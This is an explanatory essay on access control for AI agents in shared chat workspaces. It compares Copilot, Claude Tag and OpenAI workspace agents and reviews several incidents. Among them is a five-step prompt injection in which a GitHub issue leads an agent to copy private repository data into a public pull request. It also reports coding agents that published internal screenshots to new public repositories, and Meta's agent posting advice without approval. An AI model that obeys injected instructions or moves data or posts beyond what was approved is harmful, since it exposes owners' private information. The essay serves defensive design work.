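People who see many similar prompts tend to approve them out of habit. Microsoft's support pages don't include figures for how often users approve a preview, and an approval rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose one preview in fifty contains something the others shouldn't see. A careful user would approve 98% of them, while a user who never read them would approve 100% and, after forty-nine harmless previews, would think reading them was pointless. To tell these users apart, a company would have to plant answers that clearly shouldn't be shared and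 count how many people reject them.

Copilot encourages the habit by showing the preview whenever a source is restricted, even if the answer reveals nothing sensitive, so many previews will look pointless. A better preview would name the restricted source and the members who can't read it. A message like "Priya can't open the salary table" would give Dana a reason to look again.

Even a careful asker may have no right to release information about other people's pay. A company could still let the asker approve requests for ordinary files, but send requests about pay or health to whoever is responsible for the data, as under originator control. That would be slower, but Omar has less reason to hurry than Dana.

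### Checking everyone's permissions first

In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) proposes removing the choice by applying the strict audience check before the agent retrieves anything. The agent could then retrieve only what every member may read, so neither a model's mistake nor Dana's hasty click on an approval could expose the salary table. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity and authorisation software, so he has a commercial interest in this design.

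Its first drawback is that the agent may have few documents it can use in a large channel. Suppose each of Dana's colleagues can open any given document of hers with probability 0.95, independently of the others. In a chat with two colleagues, the agent could use 0.95², or about 90%, of Dana's documents. With twenty colleagues, it could use 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real permissions follow teams, so the agent could use more than this in a channel where everyone does the same job, but in a company-wide channel it might be able to use hardly anything except public notices.

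By the same arithmetic, if an answer draws on three documents, the chance that all twenty colleagues can read all three is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The preview would prompt Dana for nearly every such answer, and Dana would soon stop reading the prompts. Approval by the asker therefore works best in small chats. For large channels, an administrator could decide once what the channel's agent may read, as with Claude Tag.

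Checking first can also produce misleading answers. If the March increase came from a bonus that appears only in the salary table, an agent limited to the budget summary might attribute the increase to hiring in sales. Nobody in the chat would know that a better source existed. The agent could warn readers that it used only material open to the whole chat, without revealing anything about the table.

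Wrong permissions are a problem for this design too. If an old setting lets all staff open the restructuring plan, the plan passes the test for every audience, and the agent may post it without asking anyone. Copilot's preview wouldn't appear either, so the stricter design offers no more protection in this case. If a permission is missing by mistake, the agent withholds something everyone should see. Kolhe accepts that "without accurate permissions, intersection computation produces wrong answers" and includes regular permission reviews in the design. Bhatt and colleagues, who also argue for checking first, leave wrong and changing access lists for later work.

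Kolhe cites four serious flaws from 2025 as support, including EchoLeak, and says that in each one the system checked access when it retrieved data but didn't check who received the output. That describes EchoLeak well, but the proposed remedy wouldn't have stopped it. When an employee uses Copilot privately, that employee is the only listed audience member, so the system would have allowed everything the employee could read. It wouldn't have counted the attacker's server, which isn't on any membership list. Stopping that kind of leak requires limits on where the agent can send data, however the company checks who may read the output.

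Combining these approaches would avoid some of these problems. The agent could first answer in the chat from sources that everyone there may read. If those weren't enough, it could give Dana a fuller answer in private and let her decide what to share. Dana could still make a mistake, but sharing the salaries would take a deliberate step, and she would see fewer prompts.

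## Claude Tag: an agent with its own access in each channel

Claude Tag puts Anthropic's Claude model into Slack, a workplace chat program. Claude has the same access for everyone in a channel, whereas what Copilot can read depends on who asks. Anyone in the channel can type @Claude to give it work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* announced a beta for business customers in June 2026, and the product was still in public beta in December.

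Dana can preview Copilot's answer before her colleagues see it, but with Claude Tag the main decision comes earlier, when an administrator who may never see the answers connects a channel to the company's systems.

### How a channel gets its access

Anthropic gives each private channel its own agent identity, while all the public channels in a Slack workspace share one. Each identity uses service accounts in the company's other systems. For example, an administrator might create an account for Claude in the company's data warehouse and store the account's key with Anthropic as a *connector*. The administrator can group connectors, code repositories and instructions into a *bundle* and attach it to one channel, a workspace or all of the company's Slack.

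Access from these three levels adds up. If A(x) is what Claude can reach through the bundles at level x, then in a given channel it can reach

A(company) ∪ A(workspace) ∪ A(channel).

Removing a bundle from a channel therefore doesn't remove what the channel inherits from the levels above it. But if two levels hold credentials for the same service, Anthropic says Claude uses the credential closest to the channel and doesn't try the other, even if the service rejects the first. An administrator can use this to give a general channel a more limited warehouse account than the rest of the workspace has.

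The default settings can grant more access than an administrator intends. According to Anthropic, a bundle applies nowhere until someone chooses a place for it, but if an administrator adds the first connector for a service from the main connectors page, it works in every channel as soon as they save it. An administrator who connects the data warehouse there, planning to limit it to the finance channel later, opens it to every channel in the meantime.

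### From Slack to the warehouse and back

Suppose Dana and Omar have a private finance channel, where Claude's warehouse account can open the budget summary and the salary table. Omar asks for a chart of payroll by month. Anthropic describes roughly this route:

1. Omar tags Claude, which starts a session in the thread under his message.
2. Claude writes and runs code in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment for that thread alone. The sandbox doesn't contain the warehouse key.
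3. The code sends a query to the warehouse. The query has to go through Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and everything outside it.
4. Agent Proxy finds the connector for the warehouse's address, takes the key from a separate store and attaches it to the query.
5. The warehouse receives a request from Claude's service account, checks what that account may read and returns the figures.
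6. Claude posts the chart in the thread.

Anthropic says Agent Proxy sends a request without credentials if the settings allow the address but no connector matches, and blocks the request if nothing allows the address.

This design limits what a prompt injection can do. A hidden instruction in a document can't make Claude reveal a key it never receives, and it can't make the sandbox send salaries to whatever server the attacker chooses. The second limit, which was missing in EchoLeak, still has gaps. A new setup can reach a list of software download sites and developer services by default, and an attacker who can read what arrives at any permitted address could collect data there. Agent Proxy also doesn't check web searches, because they run on Anthropic's own servers.

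Agent Proxy also can't distinguish the salary table from the budget summary if both are in the same warehouse. Its rules cover addresses and types of request, and Anthropic warns that they don't control which records come back. The administrator therefore has to limit the service account inside the warehouse. If a colleague later shares another folder with that account, Claude can read that folder in the channel too, even though nobody has changed Claude Tag's settings.

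### Why Claude doesn't act as the user

Anthropic gives two reasons for rejecting "act as the user" in shared channels. The first is that agents now do much of their work when nobody is present. Claude can run a report every Monday, or wait for a code change and respond days later. Anthropic says Claude has the same access whether a person or a schedule started the task. If the Monday report ran on Omar's credentials, it would fail when he left the company.

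The second reason is that several people direct the agent at once. Anthropic's example is a channel where three engineers and a product manager are fixing a bug together. No one person's access would be the right one to use every time, so Anthropic gives the agent its own permissions.

The first reason is strong, at least for scheduled work. The second shows that no one member's permissions suit the whole conversation, but that doesn't mean Claude should ignore members' permissions. A system could check the permissions of whoever sent each request or, as Kolhe proposes, use only data that all four members may read. Anthropic's design is simpler to run than either, and an administrator can cut off an identity everywhere by revoking it once.

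The administrator can also know in advance what Claude can do in a channel. Copilot can draw on different files for the same question depending on who asks it, so nobody can list beforehand what might appear in a group chat.

### Reading a repository through Claude

The main consequence, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings grant Claude access. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that serve many people and work alone. It says the question is now "what can this agent do in this compartment?"

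Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's GitHub token, according to *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), by the security company Tenable. A product manager who runs a command therefore sees only the repositories she could open herself. But if she asks Claude in the same channel, she can get an answer from any repository the administrator has connected.

Claude uses its authority here for someone who lacks it, but whether that makes it a confused deputy depends on what the administrator intended. If the administrator connected the repository so that the whole channel could ask about it, the product manager's question was authorised. If the administrator was thinking only of the three engineers, the product manager gets code that nobody decided to show her. Claude behaves the same way in both cases, and no one could tell which it was from GitHub's log or Claude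 Tag's settings.

GitHub's log records the Claude app, not the person who made the request. *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website, reports a concern raised on the technology forum Hacker News that the app's single identity also hides which channel a request came from. Pull requests (proposed code changes) do link back to the Slack thread, and Anthropic logs network calls made with the agent's credentials. An investigator would need to match GitHub's log with Anthropic's, whereas token exchange can name both the user and the agent in one credential.

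### Channel membership as access control

Tenable concludes that Slack's channel settings have become part of a company's access control. Companies normally check each person's identity in each system, but with Claude Tag, a person who joins a channel can direct an agent that already has access to those systems. Anthropic likewise warns in its documentation that the policy on who may join a public channel becomes "the effective access control" for whatever an administrator attaches there. In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel.

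Anthropic advises administrators to set each channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. This works if the members' permissions are nested, so that one person's files are a subset of everyone else's. Often they aren't. Dana may read the board memo but not disciplinary records, and Omar may read the records but not the memo, so neither is the least privileged. The safe rule is the audience check from the first section, applied to the channel as a whole. If M is the set of members and A is everything Claude can reach there, then

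M ⊆ R(s) for every source s in A.

Someone has to check this again whenever M or A changes. An administrator who connects an account with 200 documents to a channel with 30 members has in effect made 6,000 decisions about which member may read which document.

People who don't think of themselves as managing access can also change what Claude can access in a channel. An administrator can attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as `fin-*`. If someone renames a channel Claude is in from `fun-quiz` to `fin-quiz`, Claude gets the finance bundle in new threads there. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can do this, and recommends keeping powerful credentials out of broad patterns.

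Tenable sent its findings to Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic explained the access model in a reply the same day and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Tenable does not describe a flaw that Anthropic needed to patch. It advises companies to give each channel as little access as possible, review access and membership together, require approval for invitations to sensitive channels, and use each person's own permissions where the work allows it.

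That advice conflicts with Anthropic's, which says that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later. Anthropic bases this on its own use of the product, and its reasoning is plausible, since an answer that combines a ticket, a document and a database query needs access to all three. But it offers no figures, and a company that starts with generous access may post things that it can't take back when it later restricts that access.

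### What a new member gains

Suppose the company also has a public channel for budget questions, and an administrator has connected it to the same warehouse account. Priya can join without asking anyone and then tell Claude to read the salary table. Joining adds less to her access to the channel's old messages. By default, Claude can search all public channels, including ones it hasn't been added to, so she could already have asked about those messages from another channel.

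The private finance channel is harder to join but gives Priya access to more. Suppose Dana invites her in December to fix a spreadsheet formula. Priya can read everything posted there before she joined, including Omar's chart and any individual salaries that came up in September. She can also ask Claude for the salary table. She can now learn the salaries, even though Tenable's point that an invitation gives the new member no new permissions is true of her own accounts.

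An answer that was safe when Claude posted it can therefore become unsafe later. If M(t) is the membership at time t, a message based on source s stays within the rules only if

M(t) ⊆ R(s) at every later time t while the message remains.

Claude's records of its work can also reveal information that it never posted. Anthropic says that Claude keeps notes for each channel, and that members can ask it to look back at earlier sessions, whose transcripts include data retrieved from connected tools. If Claude fetched every salary in October to calculate one total, Priya could plausibly ask it in December for the individual figures. Disconnecting the warehouse wouldn't prevent this, because deleting a bundle removes its credentials but leaves the notes and transcripts. An administrator can delete those by removing the channel's own settings page, which erases its sessions and memory.

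Anthropic keeps a private channel's notes out of the rest of the workspace. Claude can save general notes from public channels and read them everywhere, but in a private channel it writes only to that channel's store. These limits resemble Bell and LaPadula's two rules, since information can flow from public channels into private ones but not back. But they cover only Claude's memory. If the finance channel's accounts can edit the company wiki, Claude could still copy a salary there. And if someone makes the private channel public, its notes stay with it, so everyone who joins can ask for them.

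The rules are stricter for guests, such as contractors with limited Slack accounts. By default, Claude stops answering in any channel that includes a guest. An administrator can instead choose "Channel only", which removes everything Claude inherits from the workspace but keeps what the administrator attached directly to the channel. In the finance channel, this setting could expose salary data. The administrator attached the warehouse account to that channel alone, so Claude would keep it, and a visiting auditor could ask for the salary table.

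Companies on the Enterprise plan can also restrict Claude to people with certain roles. If Priya lacks the role, Claude won't act on her requests, but she can still read its answers to Dana and Omar.

### Personal connectors in channels

In June, Anthropic said that because no personal credentials were involved, a channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents." *Claude Tag* reports that on 24 September Anthropic added a way to use those credentials, and notes the tension with the earlier claim. A *personal connector* links Claude to a tool, such as a calendar or files, through a member's own account. Claude can now use a member's personal connectors in a channel, but only for that member's requests.

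The feature addresses the complaint that Claude can't reach most of what people need for their work when a channel's shared access is limited. Many companies limit it because they want access to depend on the person.

Suppose Dana asks in a channel whether the budget summary matches what the board approved. Claude can read the summary through the channel's account, but only Dana can open the board memo. Claude shows her a private prompt with three choices. "Allow" lets Claude use her connectors and post the result, unless an automatic check finds something sensitive. "Allow with review" shows her every result before Claude posts it. "Don't allow" blocks this request, though a later request can prompt her again.

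The automatic check flags results that mention pay, personnel changes, medical information, unannounced plans and several other topics, and the company can add its own. Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee," and says the check doesn't consider whether other people in the channel have the same access. If the memo contains a harmless-looking sentence about renting the third floor, the check might let it through even though only Dana is allowed to read the memo. Copilot's preview in group chats has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on who can read the sources.

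Dana can save her choice for future requests, and it applies in every channel. This is convenient but risky, because if she saves "Allow" while talking to Omar, Claude won't ask again before using her files to answer a question in a channel with 400 people. A company on the Enterprise plan can require members to review every result that uses personal connectors. The cheaper Team plan doesn't have this setting. On either plan, administrators can't turn the feature off entirely without restricting the connectors themselves.

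Other members can't use Dana's connectors. Anthropic designed Claude to treat a reply from Priya in the thread, such as "also list the other items in the memo," as information about Dana's task, not as an instruction. Priya's own requests run with the channel's access. Only Dana can open the detailed record of the work, but everyone, including people who join later, can read what Claude posts. Claude still reads Priya's message while it has access to Dana's files, so preventing her from taking over the task depends partly on the model's judgement.

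Claude Tag therefore uses different access in different places:

| How the work starts | Access Claude uses |
|---|---|
| A member asks in a channel | The channel's accounts, plus that member's own connectors if they agree |
| A scheduled task runs in a channel | The channel's accounts only |
| A member asks in a group direct message | The workspace's accounts, plus that member's own connectors if they agree |
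| A member with a connected Claude account asks in a one-to-one direct message | That member's own connectors |

### Has the user-level check arrived?

In June, Anthropic announced plans for two more controls. One would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allow it. The other would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access.

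The first control appears not to have shipped. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still stated that "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked," which would be false if Claude checked each user's permissions. The status of the second is less clear. According to the documentation, members can approve tool and permission requests in a thread and guests can't, but it doesn't specify whether these approvals are the promised one-time grants. Anthropic's *Release notes* list neither control up to 6 November, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't shipped, because the notes also omit personal connectors in channels, which did ship.

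The user-level check would fix the repository problem, since a product manager without access to the code could no longer get it by asking Claude. But, as with any rule based only on the user and the agent, Priya could still see a salary when Dana asks for it. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to check the access of everyone who can read the channel, which it has not announced plans to do so far.

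### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI lets the person who builds an agent choose between the two kinds of access. Its workspace agents, which companies can run in ChatGPT or Slack, connect to apps such as Google Drive and SharePoint. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder selects for each app either an "end-user account", where each person signs in as themselves, or an "agent-owned account", where everyone shares one connection.

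OpenAI requires shared connections for every app the agent uses in Slack, which largely removes the choice. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run while each person who calls the agent signs in. In ChatGPT, the agent can ask Priya to connect her Drive account before it continues.

This seems to be a limit of OpenAI's April design more than of Slack. Anthropic's personal connectors work in Slack because members link their accounts beforehand, so Claude needs only a click from someone who is already there. But neither company can ask a person for approval when a scheduled task starts at 3 a.m., so a shared account is hard to avoid for that kind of work.

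An "agent-owned" connection may still use a person's account. If a builder connects their own Drive, everyone who uses the agent may be able to read that builder's files and act in the builder's name. OpenAI repeatedly warns against this and recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs. In July, Tenable found a similar arrangement in Claude Tag. For services other than GitHub that connect through OAuth, such as Google Drive, a bundle reused the credential of the administrator who had connected the service. Anthropic now tells administrators to create a separate account for Claude in each tool. A company that doesn't do this combines the drawbacks of both designs, because the agent has one person's broad access and everyone in the channel can use it.

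OpenAI also lets builders restrict an agent's actions. A rule might let the agent send email only to addresses at the company's domain, or read only one document. The email rule is a crude audience check because it blocks outsiders but not the wrong colleagues. OpenAI says that these rules limit what the agent can ask an app to do and don't filter what the app returns. For example, an agent that may not search for "confidential" can still receive a confidential email when it searches for "March".

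### Which leaks it prevents and which it creates

Agent-held access helps keep one person's private files out of a shared channel. If none of the agent's accounts in the finance channel can open the board memo, Dana can't expose it there with a careless question unless she agrees to use her own connectors. This also limits attackers. A prompt injection in a channel with access only to the budget summary can expose the summary but nothing from Dana's mailbox, whereas an attack on Dana's Copilot could target everything she can read.

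In exchange, it allows leaks between colleagues that inherited access would have stopped. Priya couldn't get the salary table by asking Copilot, because Copilot searches with her permissions. With Claude Tag, she only needs to be in a channel where the agent has access to the table. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. One person might connect the warehouse to the channel in June and another might invite Priya in December, each for a good reason and without knowing what the other had done.

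The design therefore suits channels whose members already have the same rights to the data. An on-call team that shares monitoring tools and deployment records risks little by letting any member query them through Claude. The design is much less suitable for pay, health and personnel records, because the people who discuss them often have different rights, and one member who shouldn't see the data is enough to cause a disclosure.

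For a question about salaries, Dana's safest option in Claude Tag is a one-to-one direct message, where Claude uses her own access and only she sees the answer. If she wants to include Omar, a private channel with the salary table attached would work better than a group direct message, as long as nobody later adds Priya or anyone else who shouldn't see salaries. Administrators can't give a single group message its own access, so Claude could open the table there only through Dana's or Omar's personal connectors, or through an account that serves the whole workspace.

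## Three incidents: GitHub, Drift and Meta

Dana's company is fictional, but agents and the products built around them have also exposed real data. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved different kinds of authority: a user's token, the tokens a chat product held for its customers, and an engineer's power to change internal systems. The first was a demonstration by researchers. A much larger case from September 2026 closely resembles that demonstration but had no attacker.

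### Private data in a public pull request

GitHub keeps code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger could use an issue to get data from the owner's private repositories.

Two researchers at the security company, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, used an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They connected it to Claude Desktop, an Anthropic app, through GitHub's own MCP server. The attack had five steps:

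1. A stranger files an issue on the Pacman repository that contains instructions for an agent.
2. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue and follows the instructions.
4. It opens the private repositories and collects information about the owner.
5. It puts that information in a pull request on the Pacman repository, where anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the owner's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of private projects.

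GitHub's permission checks worked throughout. The owner had the right to read the private repositories and to post on the public one, so an agent with the owner's token could do both. The harm came from copying private data into the public repository, which a system can't detect if it only checks whether each request is permitted. A token that named both the owner and the agent would have made the log clearer but wouldn't have prevented the leak.

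An agent with its own account would have been safe here if that account could open only the Pacman repository. A token limited to that repository would have had the same effect. But the owner presumably wants help with private projects too, and giving the agent access to everything once is easier than changing its access for each job.

Invariant Labs suggests letting the agent use only one repository per session. After the agent's first call to a repository, the software blocks calls to any other. In the demonstration, the agent would have read the Pacman issues and then failed to open anything private. The rule is easy to enforce because the software doesn't need to track what the agent copied. However, it also blocks harmless work, such as copying a fix from one public project to another. And it covers only a list of GitHub actions, so an agent that can send email could still read one private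 repository and email out the contents.

An audience check is more selective. It would stop the agent from posting a private repository's contents in a public pull request, because anyone can read the pull request but perhaps only the owner can read the repository. It would still let the agent use public code in a private project.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped this attack. An agent that handles strangers' bug reports will sometimes read malicious text, so its designer has to limit what else it can read or where it can write.

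The owner also had a chance to stop the attack. By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call, and someone who had asked about Pacman might have wondered why the agent wanted to open a private repository. The researchers say many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but they give no figures.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server, because the flaw is in how the whole agent system is put together. A few months later, GitHub added a partial safeguard that scans for credentials in agents' tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scan takes some account of where data is going, but it wouldn't have caught the owner's salary, which isn't a credential.

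The demonstration shows that the attack worked on Claude Opus 4, then a new model, but not how often such attacks succeed. The company also sells software that enforces the rule it recommends. Still, EchoLeak combined the same three ingredients in Copilot.

### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026 the security company Glow found that coding agents had been publishing private material without any malicious instructions. Its *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images included customer billing records.

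Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the cause to an ordinary task. Developers often ask an agent to change a program and then attach before-and-after screenshots. GitHub's command-line tool could add text to a pull request but not pictures. A person could drag the picture into a web browser instead, but an agent working in a terminal couldn't. Some agents created a new public repository, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull request. When Glow reproduced the problem in a lab, the agent's recorded reasoning included the words "so I created a new public repo".

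Inherited access made these leaks harder to find. Heaton cites Glow's figure that 93% of cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username. A company that searched only its own GitHub organisation would have missed those cases. Software that looks for leaked passwords would probably have missed them too, because it reads text, not pictures.

If the agent had used a company-owned account without permission to create public repositories, it could not have published the screenshots this way. But an administrator would have had to think to remove that permission. Otherwise, the agent could have made the same mistake, though in a place where the company was more likely to look.

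Invariant Labs' version of the rule of one repository per session might not have helped, because it checks calls to an MCP server and these agents used a command-line program. The company would have needed a similar check on that program or a limit in the developer's token.

The developers could review the agent's work, but the review didn't reveal that the screenshot files were public. The screenshots appeared in the private pull request as the developer had asked, with no obvious sign of the leak. To catch it, a reviewer needed to check each image's address as well as the image.

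This is stronger evidence of harm than the Pacman demonstration, because it involves real companies and many separate mistakes. But the total doesn't show how many of the images were sensitive or how many strangers saw them, and Glow sells security products.

### The tokens Drift held for its customers

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift stored OAuth tokens so it could keep using those connections.

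According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder who took those tokens first got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

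Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the report, cited "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". These don't strictly conflict, because Larsen was counting organisations that might have been affected. His colleague Tyler McLellan said one token stolen from Salesloft had let the intruder reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

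The intruder exported Salesforce records of customers, users, sales and support requests, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft had first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

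Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed account of the intrusion into its Salesforce system. The intruder logged in on 12 August and explored the system at times over the next few days. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the copying. The text contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens. The company replaced them all and found no suspicious use. It learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the connection.

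The Drift incident matters here because of the access the product held. Its tokens worked whether or not Drift was doing anything for a customer, so anyone who had them could use them at any time. No one tricked Drift's chat agent, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its language model made a mistake.

Inherited access wouldn't have suited the job. The person chatting on a company's website is usually a stranger with no right to open its Salesforce records, and the company's staff may be offline. Drift therefore needed some access of its own, but perhaps less than it had. An agent that records a visitor's question has to create a new entry and might need to look up an existing one, but it seems to have no need to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside products only the access they need and never an administrator's account.

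Salesforce could also have checked where the requests came from. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses. The intruder connected from other addresses, including those of rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those requests. It might not have stopped an intruder who could also send requests from inside Drift's cloud systems.

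Shorter lifetimes are a weaker defence than they seem, because a thief who also takes the refresh tokens can keep renewing the access. Replacing all the credentials regularly helps more, and Cloudflare now does this every week for services connected to its Salesforce system. The intruder first logged in there about 109 hours before copying the cases. If the company had already been replacing Drift's credentials once every 168 hours, at a time unrelated to the attack, the chance of a replacement during that gap would have been

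109 / 168 ≈ 65%.

But an intruder who started the three-minute export immediately after logging in would almost always finish before the credentials were next replaced. Replacing credentials also gives little protection if the thief can still get into where the product stores them.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. In the meantime it replaced customers' OAuth tokens and its own credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. For much of that time, customers had no reason to suspect that anyone might steal their tokens.

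### A forum answer at Meta

In March 2026 an agent at Meta gave bad technical advice, and an engineer who followed it exposed company and user data to other staff for about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident, but accounts differ on what the agent did without permission.

At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, which gave unauthorised people access to systems containing sensitive data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report.

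In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." A notice at the bottom of the post identified it as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. Clayton added that a person could have given the same bad advice. According to Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (2026), Meta also said that the data hadn't leaked outside the company.

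Clayton's statement doesn't settle whether anyone approved the agent's reply. The Verge reports that only the engineer who used the agent was meant to see the answer, but that it isn't clear whether the engineer planned to post it. Knowles says that an engineer asked the agent for help and carried out its suggestion, and doesn't mention a forum post. The claim that the agent posted without approval therefore rests mainly on the internal documents that The Information saw.

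The reports also conflict on smaller details. *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026) says the employee who asked the original question followed the advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted over two hours, while The Verge says almost two.

The agent may also have contributed less to the harm than the headlines suggest. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) cites an employee who told The Information that other security problems made the incident more severe. It also reports that there was no evidence anyone took advantage of the access.

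None of these accounts suggests that the agent had read the exposed data. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". The engineer who followed the agent's advice had enough authority to expose the data, so narrowing the agent's data access would probably have made no difference.

An audience check on the forum post would probably have passed as well, since technical instructions may contain nothing secret. The company needed a check on the change that the engineer made. If R(s) is a source's reader set before a change and R′(s) is its reader set afterwards, a system could ask for a second person's approval whenever

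R′(s) ⊄ R(s),

that is, whenever the change would let in anyone new. Engineers add colleagues to projects all the time, so a company might apply this only to sensitive data. It also works only if software can predict who will gain access. That is easy for a list of names but harder for a setting deep in a server, and the public accounts don't describe what Meta's engineer changed.

An experienced engineer who reviewed the answer before the agent posted it might have noticed the danger. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, told Down that an engineer with two years at a company has a sense of which systems affect customers, while an agent has only what is in its prompt or its training. But the engineer who used the agent had asked it for help with the question, and may not have known the answer either.

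### Which control would have stopped each incident

| | Pacman demonstration | Screenshots | Drift | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority used | The owner's token | Mostly developers' own accounts | Tokens the product held | The agent's ability to post, then an engineer's power to change systems |
| What moved | Salary and other private details | Internal images | Customer records and credentials | Bad advice, which led to the exposure of company and user data |
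| Who could see it | Anyone | Anyone | The intruder | Unauthorised staff |
| Narrower token | Stops it | Stops it, if the token can't create public repositories | Reduces what the intruder can take | No effect on the data |
| Shorter token lifetime | No effect | No effect | Helps if the intruder can't renew the token | No effect |
| Check on the destination | Stops it | Stops it | No effect if the check is in the agent | Could keep the answer off the forum |
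| Review before posting | Stops it if the owner notices | Works only if the reviewer checks where the images are | No effect | Might catch the mistake |

Shorter token lifetimes help least in the two GitHub cases because the agent leaked the data while it was still working for the user. A five-minute token could have lasted long enough for either leak, and a shorter-lived one might also have stopped the legitimate work.

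Drift is the one incident of the three in which a destination check inside the agent would not have helped, because the intruder bypassed the chat agent and sent requests straight to Salesforce. Anyone who steals an agent's credentials can bypass an approval button, or any other safeguard inside the agent, in the same way. A company therefore needs some limits at the service that holds the data, even if it trusts the agent's software.

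For the two GitHub cases, the choice is mainly between a narrower token and a check on the destination. The token is simpler, and it works even if the agent misunderstands everything it reads. But someone has to decide in advance which repositories a job needs, and a job that needs both a private and a public repository could still leak data. A destination check can handle that job if the data that went into the message can be traced. Tracing is easy when the agent opens one file and uploads it unchanged. It is much harder when a model has read forty files and written its own paragraph, which is the problem CaMeL and Fides address.

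## CaMeL and Fides: controls that follow the data

A paragraph that a model writes from many files has no access list, and its wording may not show which files the model used. *Information-flow control* (IFC) attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything a program makes from that data. CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025, do this for AI agents.

### Denning's lattice and labels that name readers

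The theory dates from 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, separated the right to access information from the right to pass it on. Every piece of data in her model belongs to a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. An operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything made from two inputs. A program may store a result made from classes A and B in a place with class C only if

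A ⊕ B → C.

The classes form a *lattice*, which here means that any two classes have a least restrictive class that data from both may flow into. The operator must return that class. If it returned a less restrictive one, a program not allowed to copy a secret number could add zero to it and copy the result. Bell and LaPadula's labels form one such lattice.

Levels such as Secret suit an army better than a company, which mostly has lists of people. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, put those lists into the label. Each owner of the data names the people who may read it, and the *effective reader set* contains only the people on every owner's list. A result made from several sources keeps all their lists, so its readers are

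R(output) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ).

When a text is made from several sources, only people allowed to read all of them may read the text. A program may write the text to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the text.

### The label on Dana's answer

Suppose Dana asks in the channel why payroll costs rose in March, and the agent answers from the budget summary and the salary table. The answer's readers are

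{Dana, Omar, Priya} ∩ {Dana, Omar} = {Dana, Omar}.

Priya reads the channel, so the system blocks the post. It would do so whether the agent fetched the table with Dana's token or its own service account, because the label comes from the data. The label also addresses the confused deputy problem. If Priya asks for the table in a private chat and the agent's account can open it, the system still blocks the answer.

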